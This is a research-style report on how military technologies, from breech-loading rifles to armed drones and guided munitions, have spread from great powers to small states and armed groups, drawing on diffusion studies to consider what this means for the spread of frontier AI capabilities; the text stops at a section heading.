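# How fast advanced military technologies have spread from great powers to small states, and what that implies for frontier AI

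## What counts as spread, and how long it has taken since 1816

The diffusion of military technology is the spread of weapons from the states that first build and field them to other states and to armed groups. Political scientists and economists study it because it changes who can threaten whom. An army that is the only one with a weapon has an edge, but that edge shrinks once its neighbours have the weapon too. A militia that gets the weapon can trouble governments that used to ignore it. The same question now arises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If a dangerous capability appears first in a handful of American or Chinese laboratories, smaller states and non-state groups may have it months or years later, and the length of that delay matters a good deal. The spread of weapons since 1816 provides two centuries of dates for comparison.

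### Actors, lags and routes

A great power can design, build and operate the most advanced weapons of its time across many fields. Today the great powers are chiefly the United States and China, with Russia included in some fields. A second-tier supplier, such as Israel, Turkey or Iran, makes and exports advanced weapons but falls short of that standard. In this report, a small state is one that cannot develop the technology in question alone, whatever its population, and has to buy it, copy it or receive it. An armed group is an organised fighting force that is not a recognised government, such as the Houthis in Yemen or Islamic State. Armed groups and weaker allies often rely on a patron, a state that supplies them with weapons, parts, training or intelligence.

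A weapon's "arrival" can mean three different events, and people who disagree about how fast weapons spread are often dating different ones. Each event has its own lag, counted in years from the leader's first combat use of the technology. The ownership lag ends when another actor first possesses the technology, the use lag ends when that actor first uses it in combat, and the effect lag ends when that actor gets a comparable military result.

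The breech-loading rifle, which is loaded from the rear of the barrel instead of the muzzle, shows how many years can separate a weapon's acceptance, its issue to soldiers, and proof of its worth in war. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, trace the first practical model, the Dreyse needle gun, through the army of Prussia, where it was invented. Prussia nominally accepted the rifle in 1841 and issued it to soldiers in 1848. It fired three to five times as fast as muzzle-loading guns and let soldiers reload lying down, but its superiority became clear only in the wars against Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, about a quarter of a century after its acceptance.

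France's lag behind Prussia in breech-loading rifles starts in 1849, when Prussian troops used the needle gun against that year's risings. France adopted its own breech-loader, the Chassepot, in 1866 and first fired it in battle in 1867, an ownership lag of 17 years and a use lag of 18. In 1870 the Chassepot had a much longer range than the needle gun, but France lost the war. The effect lag is 21 years if a comparable result means winning firefights, but France never achieved that result with the Chassepot if it means winning a war against a major power.

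Weapons spread by several routes. The simplest is purchase. Krupp, the German steelmaker, showed a breech-loading cannon at the World's Fair of 1873 and then sold it to numerous countries. A patron may give weapons away. A state with factories may copy them, as Germany and the major Allied powers loosely did when the Soviet T-34 tank of 1940 led them to rethink their own designs. Theft and leaks matter most when the valuable part is a design or a piece of code, because it can be copied without removing the original. Some weapons begin as civilian goods. The pilots who made the first air attacks threw grenades or fired pistols from small civilian planes. States can also inherit arms when an empire breaks up or a rebel army becomes a national one.

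No single number describes how long "spread" takes, partly because each route has a different bottleneck. A seller can refuse, a patron can lose interest, and copying requires an industrial base. Adapting civilian goods requires little besides ingenuity.

### Why average delays mislead

Averages of adoption lags tend to understate how long weapons take to spread. In an invented example, three of five states adopt a weapon after 10, 15 and 20 years, and the other two still have not adopted it by year 40. The average lag is 15 years if a researcher leaves those two out. It is 25 years if the researcher counts each of them as 40, which is still too low because they have yet to adopt.

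| Treatment of the two holdouts (toy example) | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | Mean of 15 years |
| Keep them in and take the median of all five | Median of 20 years |
| Count each at 40 years, the least its lag can be | Mean of 25 years |
| Count each at 50 years, an assumed ceiling | Mean of 29 years |

The mean of 15 years covers only the states that adopted, so it is a poor guide to all five. The median is 20 years, the time the middle state took, and it will stay the same whether or not the holdouts adopt later.

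The bias is worse for young technologies. If the researcher had looked in year 16, only the two fastest states would have adopted, and their mean would have been 12.5 years. Any new technology seems to spread quickly because the slow adopters have not adopted it yet and so are missing from the average. This effect appears repeatedly in the real data.

### Two centuries of arms adoption

The widest record of which states had which weapons, and when, is the arms technology dataset that Hariri and Wingender built for Correlates of War, a long-running academic project on conflict between states. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in April 2026, describes the current version, which follows 31 technologies in eight categories across all states. The 2025 working paper covered 29 technologies in seven categories: small arms, machine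 guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. Hariri and Wingender originally left out the eighth category, ballistic missiles, because they set out to study how governments repress their own people, and governments rarely fire ballistic missiles at home. The lag estimates discussed below come from the working paper and cover its 29 technologies.

A state "uses" a technology in a given year if it is part of the equipment of the military or another branch of government. Prototypes and samples from a manufacturer do not count. The first year of use is the year of adoption. Once the state moves on to something better in the same category, the older technology counts as superseded. French breech-loading artillery, for instance, is coded 0 (not in use) before 1877, 1 (in use) from 1877 to 1897, and 9 (superseded) from 1898, when the army adopted a gun with a recoil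 mechanism. The adoption lag is the number of years between the first adoption by any state and adoption by the state in question. Germany adopted recoil-absorbing guns in 1904, six years after France, so its lag is six years.

This is close to an ownership lag, although it is measured from when the first state equips itself with a technology, not from when that state first uses it in combat. The difference can matter. For example, the working paper dates the armed drone from 1995, when the American Predator appeared, but the Predator began as an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft and fired its first missile in combat in 2001.

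The record covers only possession. A state with four jet fighters and no competent pilots scores the same as one with four hundred and a good air force. Hariri and Wingender defend this choice by arguing that sources before the twentieth century rarely give quantities, and that armies tend to re-equip fast once they commit to a new weapon. Russia, for example, adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million of them within five years. The argument is persuasive for rifles but much less so for jets, because a poor state may buy one squadron and stop. The record also leaves out armed groups, military organisation and doctrine, and equipment that does not itself kill, such as radar. It includes guided bombs only as one feature of a generation of fighter aircraft, so tracking their spread requires other data.

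Within those limits, the coverage is very good. Hariri and Wingender drew on about 500 sources, from Krupp's trade registers to declassified intelligence reports. For 95.5 per cent of the 5,320 state-technology pairs, they know either the exact year of adoption or that adoption fell outside the period.

The share of states that have a given weapon follows an S-curve over time, with a few early adopters, then rapid spread, then a slow tail of late adopters. The breech-loading rifle is the textbook case. Most of the delay came before the wars of the 1860s proved its value. Only a few of Prussia's allies had adopted it before then, but by 1870 only a few states were still without it. Hariri and Wingender compare the rifle with four other technologies: recoil-absorbing artillery, the early tank, the first generation of jet fighters and the armed drone. None of these four reached every state within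 fifty years, though armed drones have not yet been around that long. Tanks and jets cost more per unit than rifles, and some countries, especially small ones, went without them and relied on alliances or geographic distance for protection.

Western European states, Russia and the United States have the shortest lags, but even they average between five and ten years because no single state led throughout. Prussia and then Germany led for much of the nineteenth century, and the United States for most of the twentieth. In their map of these averages, Hariri and Wingender assign a lag of 50 years to any weapon a state never adopted and cap longer lags at 50 years. This avoids the worst of the bias in the toy example, but the figure for weapons never adopted is made up.

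To find out what separates fast adopters from slow ones, they fit a regression of the form

lag(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) + *a*(*j*) − *β*·*X*(*i*, *j*) + error

for state *i* and technology *j*. The term *a*(*j*) absorbs whatever makes a particular weapon slow or fast for everyone, such as its price. The term *a*(*i*) does the same for a particular state. *X* holds yes-or-no facts about the state around the time the weapon first appeared, and *β* gives the years each fact saves.

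States with above-median income per head adopted 6.3 years sooner than those below the median, or about 4.5 years sooner when the regression also controls for war, neighbours, material strength and democracy. Six years is a small gap given how much rich and poor countries differ in almost everything else, but it is probably an underestimate. For this comparison, Hariri and Wingender drop the non-adopters instead of assigning them 50 years, so a poor state that never bought a jet fighter does not lengthen the average for poor states.

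When the regression compares each state only with itself across different weapons, income no longer predicts how soon it adopts them, mainly because a country's income rank hardly changes. War and neighbours still have an effect. A state that was at war in the first ten years after a weapon appeared adopted it about 2.5 years sooner than it otherwise would have, and a state whose neighbour adopted it within those ten years adopted it about 3.2 years sooner. Wealth seems to determine roughly how early a state adopts weapons relative to others, and fear leads it to adopt them somewhat sooner.

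### Arms against civilian technology

Economists have also measured how long civilian technologies take to spread. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, updates this work with mobile networks and green energy. It found an average lag of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries, with a range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 117 for mechanical spindles.

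The gap between 41 years and the five to ten years of the leading military powers does not show that arms spread several times faster, because the 41 years is an average over the whole world. The two periods are also measured differently. Fink and colleagues count from invention, which for the electric car means a General Motors prototype of 1973 that hardly anyone could buy, and they infer the date of arrival from the shape of a country's usage curve instead of looking it up. They also discard estimates that are implausible or too imprecise, which leaves 57 per cent of the pairings.

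The gap between rich and poor countries is a better basis for comparison. Advanced economies typically adopted a civilian technology 20 to 80 years before the global average, and African countries mostly adopted it 10 to 50 years or more after the average. The six-year gap between richer and poorer arms buyers looks small by comparison, even with a generous allowance for non-adopters missing from the data.

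Hariri and Wingender found in *Jumping the Gun* (2023) that 29 military technologies useful for repression spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, a Journal of Politics Blog summary of their later work, reports that since at least 1850, non-Western countries have mostly adopted new arms much faster than other new technology. Hariri and Wingender write in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that countries centuries behind Western Europe socially and economically are often only decades behind in arms.

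Arms have spread faster than other technologies largely because weapons help rulers stay in power. They protect rulers against threats at home as well as abroad, and a small loyal force with modern arms can face down a large unarmed crowd. Steel artillery therefore reached remote countries long before the process for mass-producing steel did. Arms also spread because latecomers can buy what they could never have invented or built, but the same is true of tractors, so this doesn't explain why arms spread faster.

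Military technology can also spread faster because one ministry can re-equip a whole army, whereas thousands of firms and households must each decide to adopt a civilian technology. Hariri and Wingender give the example of copper sheathing on ships. The British Navy Board ordered it for its first large warships in 1779, and by 1786 the entire navy had it. That year only 3 per cent of the merchant ships on Lloyd's register had copper sheathing, and thirty years later the figure was still only 18 per cent. Low prices also help the cheaper weapons spread. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times what a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century.

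Fink and colleagues find that once developing economies have a civilian technology, they use it about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in when technologies arrived account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, but that the divergence in the twentieth came from how intensively countries used them. Nobody has a comparable series for weapons, but if the same pattern holds, a table of ownership dates will make follower states look closer to the leaders than they are.

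### What rivalry does to the pace

The finding that war and well-armed neighbours hasten adoption is about individual states. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) ask whether adoption also speeds up and slows down across the world at the same time. They track twenty major technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two hundred years, and find that countries adopt them faster when power is spread among many states than when a few hold most of it.

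Their model runs as follows. A government chooses how far to support a new technology, a level *s* between 0 and 1. Firms with money in the old technology offer it rewards for blocking the new one, and consumers offer rewards for letting it in. With probability *p* the country then falls into a dispute with another state, whose strength is a random draw from a range of width 2*γ*. If the two sides are badly mismatched, the weaker backs down. If they are close, neither does, and the better-equipped side is likelier to win. When *γ* is large, most disputes are mismatches and a little more technology seldom changes the outcome. When *γ* is small, most are close and it often does. Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the system as *τ* = *p*/*γ* and show that the government picks the *s* that maximises

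3*V*(*s*; *τ*) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*)

where *V* is the expected payoff from disputes and the *g* terms are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. *V* counts three times because government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses. The best *s* rises with *τ*. Competition makes the government keener on new technology and weakens the firms' will to resist it.

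They add a second channel, on the supply side, which bears more closely on weapons. A few dominant states can agree to hold a technology back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Such an agreement is harder to keep among many capable states, since each gains from selling, above all to its rivals' enemies. The evidence is limited because the twenty technologies are mostly civilian and the causal claim rests largely on changes in the concentration of power coming before changes in adoption. Still, it gives a reason to watch the number of independent sellers at least as closely as the leader's own export rules. A buyer's ability to absorb what it buys, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls adoption capacity, is a separate matter.

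### Whether spread is speeding up

Newer civilian technologies have spread faster than older ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones. Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags fell from about 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. In their regressions, for each year later that a technology was invented, the lag is about 1.2 per cent shorter in developing economies and 0.7 per cent shorter in advanced ones.

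Some of the recent drop in lags comes from the young-technology bias. 4G dates from 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so no country could have shown a lag much above 14 years. The technologies from after 1990 are also just three generations of mobile network, too few to support a general claim about modern technology. Solar power had a lag of 56 years from the first silicon cell, and electric cars had a lag of 37, which counts against the idea that technologies arrive ever faster. The kind of technology on its own explains 58 per cent of the variation in lags, compared with 28 per cent for the country.

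Acceleration is much harder to find for arms. Of the five weapons whose curves Hariri and Wingender plot, only the oldest, the breech-loading rifle, reached every state within fifty years, because it was cheap and had just brought victory in two widely watched wars. Later weapons cost more, and more states went without them. Hariri and Wingender's regression cannot show whether the spread of weapons has sped up, because the term that controls for differences between weapons also absorbs any trend over time. A recent speed-up would show first in the two technologies invented since the Cold War, armed drones and fifth-generation stealth fighters, but Hariri and Wingender leave both out of their lag estimates because these weapons have barely begun to spread.

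## Three views of who ends up with advanced weapons

Some weapons reach almost every state while others stay with a few, and scholars offer three main explanations. On the capacity view, a weapon spreads slowly when it is expensive and forces an army to reorganise, so most small states and armed groups go without it. On the commercial view, a weapon spreads quickly once civilian industry makes its parts. On the supplier view, small actors get what a patron or exporter chooses to give or sell them. If the capacity view is right, a leading state can count on a long head start. If the commercial view is right, it should prepare to face the weapon soon. If the supplier view is right, it should focus on influencing suppliers.

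### The capacity view: money and reorganisation

The fullest version of the capacity view is the adoption-capacity theory in Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that to adopt a military innovation, an actor needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit.

An innovation here means a way of fighting as well as a machine. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that it valued the ship mainly as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, and Britain fell behind them in using it.

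The theory measures an innovation's spread from its "demonstration point", when a state's action first makes the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to other states. For nuclear weapons, that was Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, or adjust their alliances. How many adopt it and how soon depend on two properties of the innovation.

Financial intensity is the amount of resources an actor has to mobilise, and it depends mostly on the price of each unit. Horowitz rates a technology that also has civilian uses as less demanding than a purely military one. Organisational capital is the part of military strength that is not equipment, namely doctrine, education and training, which he treats as a stock of ability to change. It is much harder to observe than a price, so he uses three indicators, which the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book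 Review* sets out:

- Critical task focus is how narrowly an organisation defines its job. Horowitz judges it from internal documents. The US Marines define their objectives more broadly than the US Army does, which should make them quicker to change.
- Experimentation is how much an organisation spends on trying out disruptive ideas, which he takes from budgets.
- Organisational age is the time since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. Older organisations accumulate layers of people who can block a change.

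To decide how much organisational capital an innovation requires, Horowitz looks at how much the first adopter had. If *F* stands for financial capacity and *O* for organisational capital, state *i* succeeds with innovation *j* when

*F*(*i*) > *F*(*j*) and *O*(*i*) > *O*(*j*)

Both conditions have to hold, so a rich state with a rigid army can buy the weapon and still fail to adopt the innovation. The theory's weak point is *O*(*j*), because if the first adopter was far more flexible than it needed to be, the theory overestimates how flexible other states must be.

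Horowitz chose four cases that differ as much as possible on the two properties.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who should gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | The first adopter, for a long time |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Rich states, then others as costs fall |
| Battle fleets | Medium | Medium | Major powers, including newer navies |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Young groups without settled habits |

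Aircraft carriers fit the theory best. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult, and a navy can't learn to do it through spending alone. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

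Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little from an army, because even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information and experienced scientists spread, and the Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains that a state can also spread the cost over many years. North Korea still doesn't fit easily into an account based on cost. It built a bomb with one of the world's poorest economies, and the Yale reviewer takes this as evidence that states which want a weapon badly enough will get it. Falling costs may have helped, but the government's determination very likely mattered more.

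An innovation can help a latecomer, as it did in the naval competition of the early twentieth century. HMS Dreadnought, the British all-big-gun battleship, outclassed everything built before it, so Britain's existing lead counted for less. Germany, which had been behind, gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon.

Suicide terrorism extends the theory to armed groups. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* cites an estimate of about $150 for the cost of an attack, so almost any group can afford one. The obstacles lie within the group. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland treated its volunteers' survival as part of its purpose and never adopted the tactic, according to *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), a lecture-style account of the same research from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI). Fatah, the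 Palestinian organisation led by Yasser Arafat, awarded prestige for older methods and adopted suicide attacks only in 2000, almost two decades after their modern debut in Lebanon. Know-how was also scarce, even though the method needed hardly any technology. Al-Qaeda was young and flexible and already had money, weapons and committed followers, but it still sent members to learn from Hezbollah in the 1990s.

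The capacity view would be hard to defend if poor or rigid militaries often adopted expensive, disruptive weapons soon after the leader did and used them well without outside help.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

Horowitz's theory covers both actors that could buy an innovation and those that would have to build it. The military technology scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli concentrate on building. Their 2019 paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compares Germany's imitation of the Dreadnought before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany produced a comparable ship, but China struggled despite foreign investment, trade on an unprecedented scale and extensive espionage.

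They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern weapon system has hundreds of thousands of components, which have to work together in extreme conditions and against an enemy trying to defeat them. An impurity in a turbine blade or a coding error can ruin the whole aircraft. Much of the knowledge that prevents such errors is tacit, meaning people acquire it through practice and never fully write it down. Thousands of designers, engineers and workers each hold a piece of it. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date and may leave out technical details, how to integrate the parts or how to produce the materials.

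They argue that software makes copying harder still. In an article for War on the Rocks, they give 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as an example of a relatively low error rate. At that rate, a program of one million lines would have 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines.

Mauro Gilli argued that some production skills take a long time to learn however much a government wants them. Political scientists had often objected that a sufficiently determined state would find a way. His best example in 2019 was the jet engine. China had worked on the relevant type since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

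That answer supports a long delay better than a permanent one. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) judged that China could deliver advanced weapons on a par with America's in many areas. But China has an industrial base that no small state can approach, so its eventual success is weak evidence that a small state could copy the same systems. A small state could still buy them, since the seller would handle the complex manufacturing.

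### The dispute over age and size

Gilli and Gilli agree with Horowitz that organisation slows the spread of many innovations, but they dispute his evidence on suicide terrorism, the only one of his four cases about armed groups. In a statistical analysis of 233 groups, 41 of which adopted the tactic, he found that younger groups were more likely to adopt it. He took this as a sign that younger groups were more flexible.

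In their 2014 critique, *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli proposed that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. Horowitz had borrowed the language of "disruptive" innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose work explains why large firms, not old ones as such, miss such changes. Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that larger groups might be less likely to adopt an innovation, but lacked the data to test this. Gilli and Gilli tested it by sorting the groups into four size bands. Size had no effect in some versions of the test, while in others larger groups were more likely to adopt, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

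They also object to how Horowitz calculated age. He subtracted the year a group began from 2006, whether or not it still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year had an age of 23. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks and the wars that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use the tactic from the start, in which case their youth would not be evidence of how easily they could change.

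A group may also decline a tactic because it has no use for it. Gilli and Gilli therefore added a measure of how heavily mechanised each group's enemy was, reasoning that groups facing stronger armies have more incentive to use suicide attacks. Horowitz's main variable then lost statistical significance in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied in 2015, and *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, by Gilli and Gilli, quotes his main points. He said that his theory drew on a wide management literature, especially Rebecca Henderson's work on radical innovation, and that size was "inappropriate for testing adoption capacity theory". He said the theory's core prediction was that groups founded before 1981, when modern suicide bombing appeared, should be less likely to adopt it than later groups. He added that the size bands were too coarse, since one included groups of both 100 and 1,000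 members, and that an enemy's armoured vehicles had little relevance to most attacks, which were on stationary targets.

His reply explains why the founding date matters to the theory, but it does not answer the main objection. A group that formed after 1981 may have been more flexible, or it may have developed while the tactic was in the news. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The evidence on group size is also inconclusive, because the effect changes with the boundaries of the size bands. These problems do not undermine the theory's account of carriers, but its evidence about armed groups is considerably weaker than its evidence about navies.

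### The commercial view: cheap parts and many weapons

Mauro Gilli and his brother argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". The wars of the following years revived it and strengthened the case of people who had expected cheap weapons to spread quickly.

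Nelson and Hammes (2020) argue in *Inevitable bedfellows?* that advances in manufacturing and in particular technologies are giving states and non-state actors capabilities that only great powers used to have. T. X. Hammes, of the National Defense University in Washington, describes this change as "small, smart and many". They single out drones and cruise missiles, which smaller states could use to deter larger ones. According to a chapter from NDU Press (2020), the university's publisher, the great powers kept buying fewer, more capable systems while the price of precision was falling. Several technologies were maturing together, so an improvement in one made the others more useful.

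Civilian demand matters because it pays for development and increases the number of sellers. Horowitz's example is the railway, which let armies mass their forces much faster than before. Merchants also wanted railways to ship goods, and commercial demand helped build dense networks around the world, so no state could keep a railway advantage for long. Stealth technology has no comparable civilian market and has stayed with few states.

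In *Off the Shelf* (2020), Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed apply the commercial argument to armed groups' use of drones. A group that could never run an air force can buy a civilian drone and adapt it, without needing an arms factory or an arms dealer.

Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", by which he means large numbers of comparatively cheap uncrewed weapons that are also accurate. He and Schwartz explain that militaries used to have to choose between accuracy and numbers. Precision strike required surveillance to find targets, aircraft or ships to carry weapons, and accurate munitions. Many of these systems were very expensive, and combining them took highly trained people and new doctrine. Horowitz and Schwartz rated countries on eight technologies, from satellites to submarines, and found a strong American lead since at least the late 1980s. This fits Barry Watts's observation that long-range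 precision strike had remained nearly an American monopoly.

They argue that better manufacturing, wider knowledge of guidance, commercial satellites and advances in autonomy have since brought the basics within reach of weak states and armed groups. Their main example is Ukraine, which had the world's 57th-largest economy and ranked about 135th by income per head, yet could make four million drones a year by 2024. That scale is remarkable, although Ukraine is a favorable case for their argument because it had an established arms industry and wealthy backers.

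Low prices also let an attacker accept a low success rate. Suppose a one-way attack drone costs $40,000 and one in ten gets through. Each hit costs the attacker $400,000. If the defender fires a $1 million missile at each of the other nine drones, it spends $9 million and is still hit. Horowitz and Schwartz consider a success rate of 10 or 20 per cent financially sustainable for this reason. The attacker's advantage depends on the defender having no cheaper way to shoot down drones, so they recommend that the United States invest in cost-effective defences.

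On the commercial view, lags will shrink as more of a weapon's parts come from civilian markets, and armed groups will get the weapons soon after states do. This view would be less convincing if groups with access to the same shops still acquired the weapons years apart, or if cheap weapons stopped working once defenders adapted. Andrea Gilli is sceptical that 3D printing offers a shortcut. He told Gady that printers can make some components but not complete engines or radars, and that the parts still have to work together.

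Horowitz appears on both sides because his theory is that a weapon's speed of spread depends on its cost and organisational demands. Precision strike in 1991 scored high on both, and a cheap attack drone scores lower on both, so the theory predicts a slow spread for the first and a fast spread for the second. The Yale reviewer complains, however, that organisational capital is so loosely defined that success can be taken as evidence of it. The theory can therefore predict how a new weapon will spread only if someone rates the weapon's demands before seeing who adopts it.

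### The supplier view: patrons and exporters decide

An armed group may own a missile that far richer states lack. If another government supplied the missile, neither the group's budget nor the civilian market explains why the group has it. On the supplier view, that government's decisions are the main thing to study.

The argument has a long history in research on the arms trade. Keith Krause, in *Arms and the State* (1992), divides producers into tiers: a few states innovate, a second group adapts what they invent, and a third mostly reproduces existing designs. Most other states depend on what these producers will sell. A client's wish for a weapon matters, but the patron chooses between sending weapons and promising to fight. *To Arm or to Ally?* (2016), by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Alexander Lanoszka and Zack Cooper, argues that this choice depends on how far the patron shares the client's security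 interests and on whether the client could hold off its main enemy alone.

Scholars of proxy warfare make a similar case about armed groups. Idean Salehyan's *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010) treats support for rebels as a form of delegation. A government that backs rebels avoids some of the burden of fighting but accepts that they may use its help for their own ends. In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive support. Very weak groups are of little use to a patron, and very strong ones need less help.

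A patron can help a recipient overcome the barriers that the capacity view describes by paying for the weapon and sending instructors who know how to use it. Horowitz acknowledges that an ally may help a state acquire technology and knowledge more quickly, and his history of suicide terrorism includes several such transfers. Iranian Revolutionary Guards helped establish Hezbollah in 1982, and Hezbollah trained members of Hamas a decade later. Nelson and Hammes foresee rapid spread but still give sellers a large role, since they expect arms sales to create new technology-sharing relationships in Asia.

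Patrons can also remove a state's reason for wanting a weapon. South Korea abandoned its nuclear programme after the United States extended its protection. The Yale reviewer takes this example from Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's work on nuclear proliferation. A count of weapons would record South Korea as a non-adopter without showing that an ally's promise was the cause.

If suppliers decide who gets advanced weapons, the weapons should arrive in bursts that follow political decisions, and two similar actors with different patrons should have very different arsenals. This view would be wrong if an actor under embargo obtained an equivalent weapon about as soon as everyone else, or if a client kept making and using advanced weapons long after its patron cut it off. Horowitz and Schwartz report that the Houthis use Iranian attack drones and also produce derivatives themselves, which makes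 the group hard to classify.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on who can get the network an advanced weapon needs to work. Mauro Gilli argues that military drones need a communications architecture and other infrastructure that most countries lack. If he is right, countries can own the weapon for years before they can use it fully. Horowitz and Schwartz think that commercial satellites and autonomy now provide the basics to almost anyone. A supplier theorist would add that a patron can lend its own sensors and intelligence, but the client's capability may disappear when the patron withdraws them. The useful evidence is whether an actor can find and hit distant or moving targets, and with whose help.

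The three views differ on whether export limits delay the spread of advanced weapons. On the capacity view, limits do little to delay the spread of the most complex systems, since few states could copy or absorb them anyway. On the commercial view, limits fail because ordinary shops sell the parts. Only the supplier view treats limits as central, and Milner and Solstad's model implies that they work best when there are few sellers. Testing the effect of limits fairly requires estimating when the buyer would have obtained the weapon without them, because a long delay may have been due to cost.

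Analysts disagree about how much military effect comes from merely possessing a weapon. Horowitz notes that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate its armies rapidly. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) places drones within a much older contest between hiding and finding in air warfare, which gives a defender ways to respond. Advocates of precise mass reply that a weapon can place a heavy burden on an enemy even when most of the attacks fail. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success, since an armed group that wants to make shipping expensive needs far less from a weapon than a state that wants to win a war.

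**Whether software differs from hardware.** Horowitz wrote in 2018 that capabilities based on hardware often spread more slowly than those based on software. Gilli and Gilli treat software as one more reason a fighter jet is hard to imitate. These claims are compatible because writing reliable software for one's own aircraft is very different from copying a program that already works. Suppliers can stop shipping spare parts for a jet, but they have less control over software once it leaks. Horowitz adds that training an advanced AI model may take more computing power than most countries can afford, which would favour the leaders. Running the finished model takes much less, so an actor that could never have trained it may still be able to use a copy.

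## Guided munitions: the weapons spread, the targeting networks lagged

A guided munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that corrects its course towards a target after launch. To use one well, an army also needs a targeting network, meaning the sensors, communications and command staff that find a target and direct a weapon to it. Many states now sell guided munitions, but for decades only the United States had a network that could find and hit a moving target on the other side of the world within minutes. How much a small state gains from the weapon alone depends mainly on whether its targets stay in one place.

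### The slow start in the United States

*Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) dates the first clear successes of guided weapons to 1943. That May, an American torpedo that homed on sound sank a German submarine, and in September German bombers sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with two radio-guided bombs. Barry Watts, a former US Air Force officer and Pentagon analyst, considers these weapons minor next to radar or the atomic bomb.

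The laser-guided bomb, which American forces first tried in combat in 1968, was much more accurate. An aircrew points a laser at the target and the bomb steers towards the lit spot. The Economist's *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021) illustrates the difference with the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, one of 27 targets that American planners listed as vital early in the war. American aircraft destroyed the other 26. The Americans lost 11 aircraft in nearly 900 sorties against the bridge over five years before laser-guided bombs brought it down. From February 1972 to February 1973, the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 of these bombs. More than 5,100 were direct hits, and half of another 4,000 landed within 25 feet of the target.

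The Air Force was nevertheless slow to change. According to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013), guided weapons made up less than 8 per cent of the munitions in the 1991 American air campaign against Iraq and over 60 per cent in the 2003 campaign. The number of unguided munitions fell from more than 210,000 to under 10,000. The United States introduced the laser-guided bomb, but it took 35 years from the bomb's first combat use to fight a major war in which most of the munitions it dropped were guided.

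Fighter pilots prized their skill at dive-bombing, and Watts thinks this made it easy for them to find reasons to ignore laser-guided bombs, which required less of it. They also had a good technical objection, since a laser needs clear air. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a satellite-guided bomb that the United States first used against Serbian targets in 1999, removed that objection. Other branches had less reason to switch. American tank crews still relied on unguided shells in 2007 because these already hit their targets at the usual ranges. Money was not the main obstacle, so the delay supports Horowitz's argument that organisations slow the adoption of weapons they can easily afford.

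A small number of guided weapons can still do a lot of damage. In 1991 the F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the sorties but struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. A ton of guided munitions typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones, which makes them attractive to an air force with few aircraft.

### Why moving targets need a network

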